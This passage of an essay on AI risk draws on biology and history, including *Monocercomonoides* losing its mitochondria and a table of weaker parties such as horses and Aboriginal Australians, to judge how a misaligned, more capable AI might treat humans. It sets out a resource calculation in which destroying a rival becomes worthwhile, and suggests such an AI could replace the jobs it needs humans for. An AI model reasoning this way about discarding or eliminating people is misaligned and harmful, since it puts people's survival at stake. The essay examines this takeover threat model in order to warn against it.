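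Domesticated animals also show that a weaker partner can survive without living well. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people want meat and eggs, but farms slaughter many of those raised for meat at about six weeks old. Pet cats do much better, probably because their owners care about them as individuals.

### The microbe that lost its mitochondria

*Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, where there is little oxygen. Many organisms in such places have shrunken mitochondria that no longer supply energy. The organisms usually keep these mitochondria because they also help make iron-sulfur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins need.

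Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, searched the genome of *Monocercomonoides* and found none of the characteristic mitochondrial proteins, but they did find genes of bacterial origin for making iron-sulfur clusters outside mitochondria. They propose that an ancestor acquired these genes from bacteria and no longer needed mitochondria to make the clusters, and that the lineage later lost its mitochondria.

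This order of events is a hypothesis, but later work supports the claim that the mitochondria were lost. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023), in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, found no sign of mitochondria in *Monocercomonoides* or two related species, and dated the loss to about 100 million years ago. Free-living relatives with the same bacterial genes have kept a reduced form of mitochondria, whose only essential job seems to be supplying part of a chemical cycle. Replacing one important function therefore did not make the organelle dispensable. A weaker partner can last a long time if it does even one job that the stronger one needs.

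### The argument that most species coexist

Some people argue from evolutionary biology that agents with conflicting goals seldom wipe each other out, and more often cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone, perhaps because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans protect bees for their pollination, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. They conclude that a misaligned AI would be more likely to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them than to destroy them.

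Most of the examples of avoidance involve parties that can still hurt each other. Jellyfish can sting, and criminal gangs, which also appear in the argument, can shoot back. The wolves and the beekeepers get something from the weaker party. None of these examples covers a case in which the stronger party has nothing to fear and nothing to gain from cooperating.

Plankton are a closer comparison, since people rarely think about them. But people also have little use for the places where plankton live. The argument's supporters accept that rainforest species have done much worse because people wanted their land. An AI with an insatiable goal would treat us more like rainforest species than like plankton.

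Greater ability can make destroying a rival the better option even if it makes avoidance easier by the same factor. This counts against the argument's further claim that greater ability shouldn't make destruction more likely on the grounds that it makes avoidance and cooperation easier too. Suppose destroying a rival uses 10 units of resources and frees up 5, while avoiding it uses 4. Destruction loses 5 units overall, so avoidance is better. If greater ability cuts what each option uses to a tenth, avoidance loses 0.4 units, but destruction gains 4 because it still frees up 5.

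Supporters add that an AI might protect humans in case they become useful later. This is a stronger argument than pointing to how many species coexist, because an AI could be unsure what it will need. But keeping a few thousand people, or just detailed records of them, might be enough, so the argument doesn't show that most people would be safe.

### Need, fear and care compared

The table sorts some of the cases by the stronger party's reasons for restraint. A dash means that the question doesn't apply.

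| Weaker party | Did the stronger party need it? | Could it or its allies hit back? | Did the stronger party care? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Australians | Little | Little | Little | Lost their land, and many died |
| Enslaved workers in the Americas | Yes | Sometimes | Little | Lived in bondage |
| Korea after 1637 | Somewhat | Somewhat | Little | Paid tribute and kept its king |
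| Kuwait in 1990 | Little | Yes, through allies | Little | Invaded, then freed |
| North Sentinel Islanders | No | Hardly | Yes | Left alone |
| American horses in 1915 | Yes | Hardly | Somewhat | 26.5 million, with mules |
| American horses in 1960 | Little | Hardly | Somewhat | 3.1 million, with mules |
| Rhizobia | Until the plant has enough nitrogen | Hardly | – | Fed, then cut off |
| Mitochondria in most species | Yes | – | – | Kept under the host's control |
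| Mitochondria in the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* | No longer | – | – | Lost |

Being needed by the stronger party kept the weaker party in existence but often left it badly off. The North Sentinel Islanders did best despite having no power and nothing to sell, but protecting them takes very little land. Among the human cases, the Aboriginal Australians had the least of all three protections, and they had something the stronger party wanted. A powerful AI could put humans in the same position.

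But we can't use these cases to estimate how often strong agents exploit weak ones, because nobody chose them at random. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* sets out to collect disasters, so it would leave out North Sentinel Island. A count of species that coexist today has the opposite problem, because it omits those that humans or other invaders wiped out.

In the human cases, both sides also belonged to the same species and differed little in ability. Enslaved people in Haiti defeated a French army and won independence in 1804, which horses could not have done. People who had never been enslaved campaigned against slavery partly because they could imagine being enslaved. An AI might have neither this sympathy nor any reason to fear a revolt. It might also lack the hatred and desire for status that made some conquerors crueller than their interests required.

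Biology offers much larger gaps in ability than history does, but evolution has no foresight. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired by chance, from bacteria, the genes they needed to replace their mitochondria. An AI that depended on humans, however, could work out which jobs it still needed them for and build machines to do those jobs.
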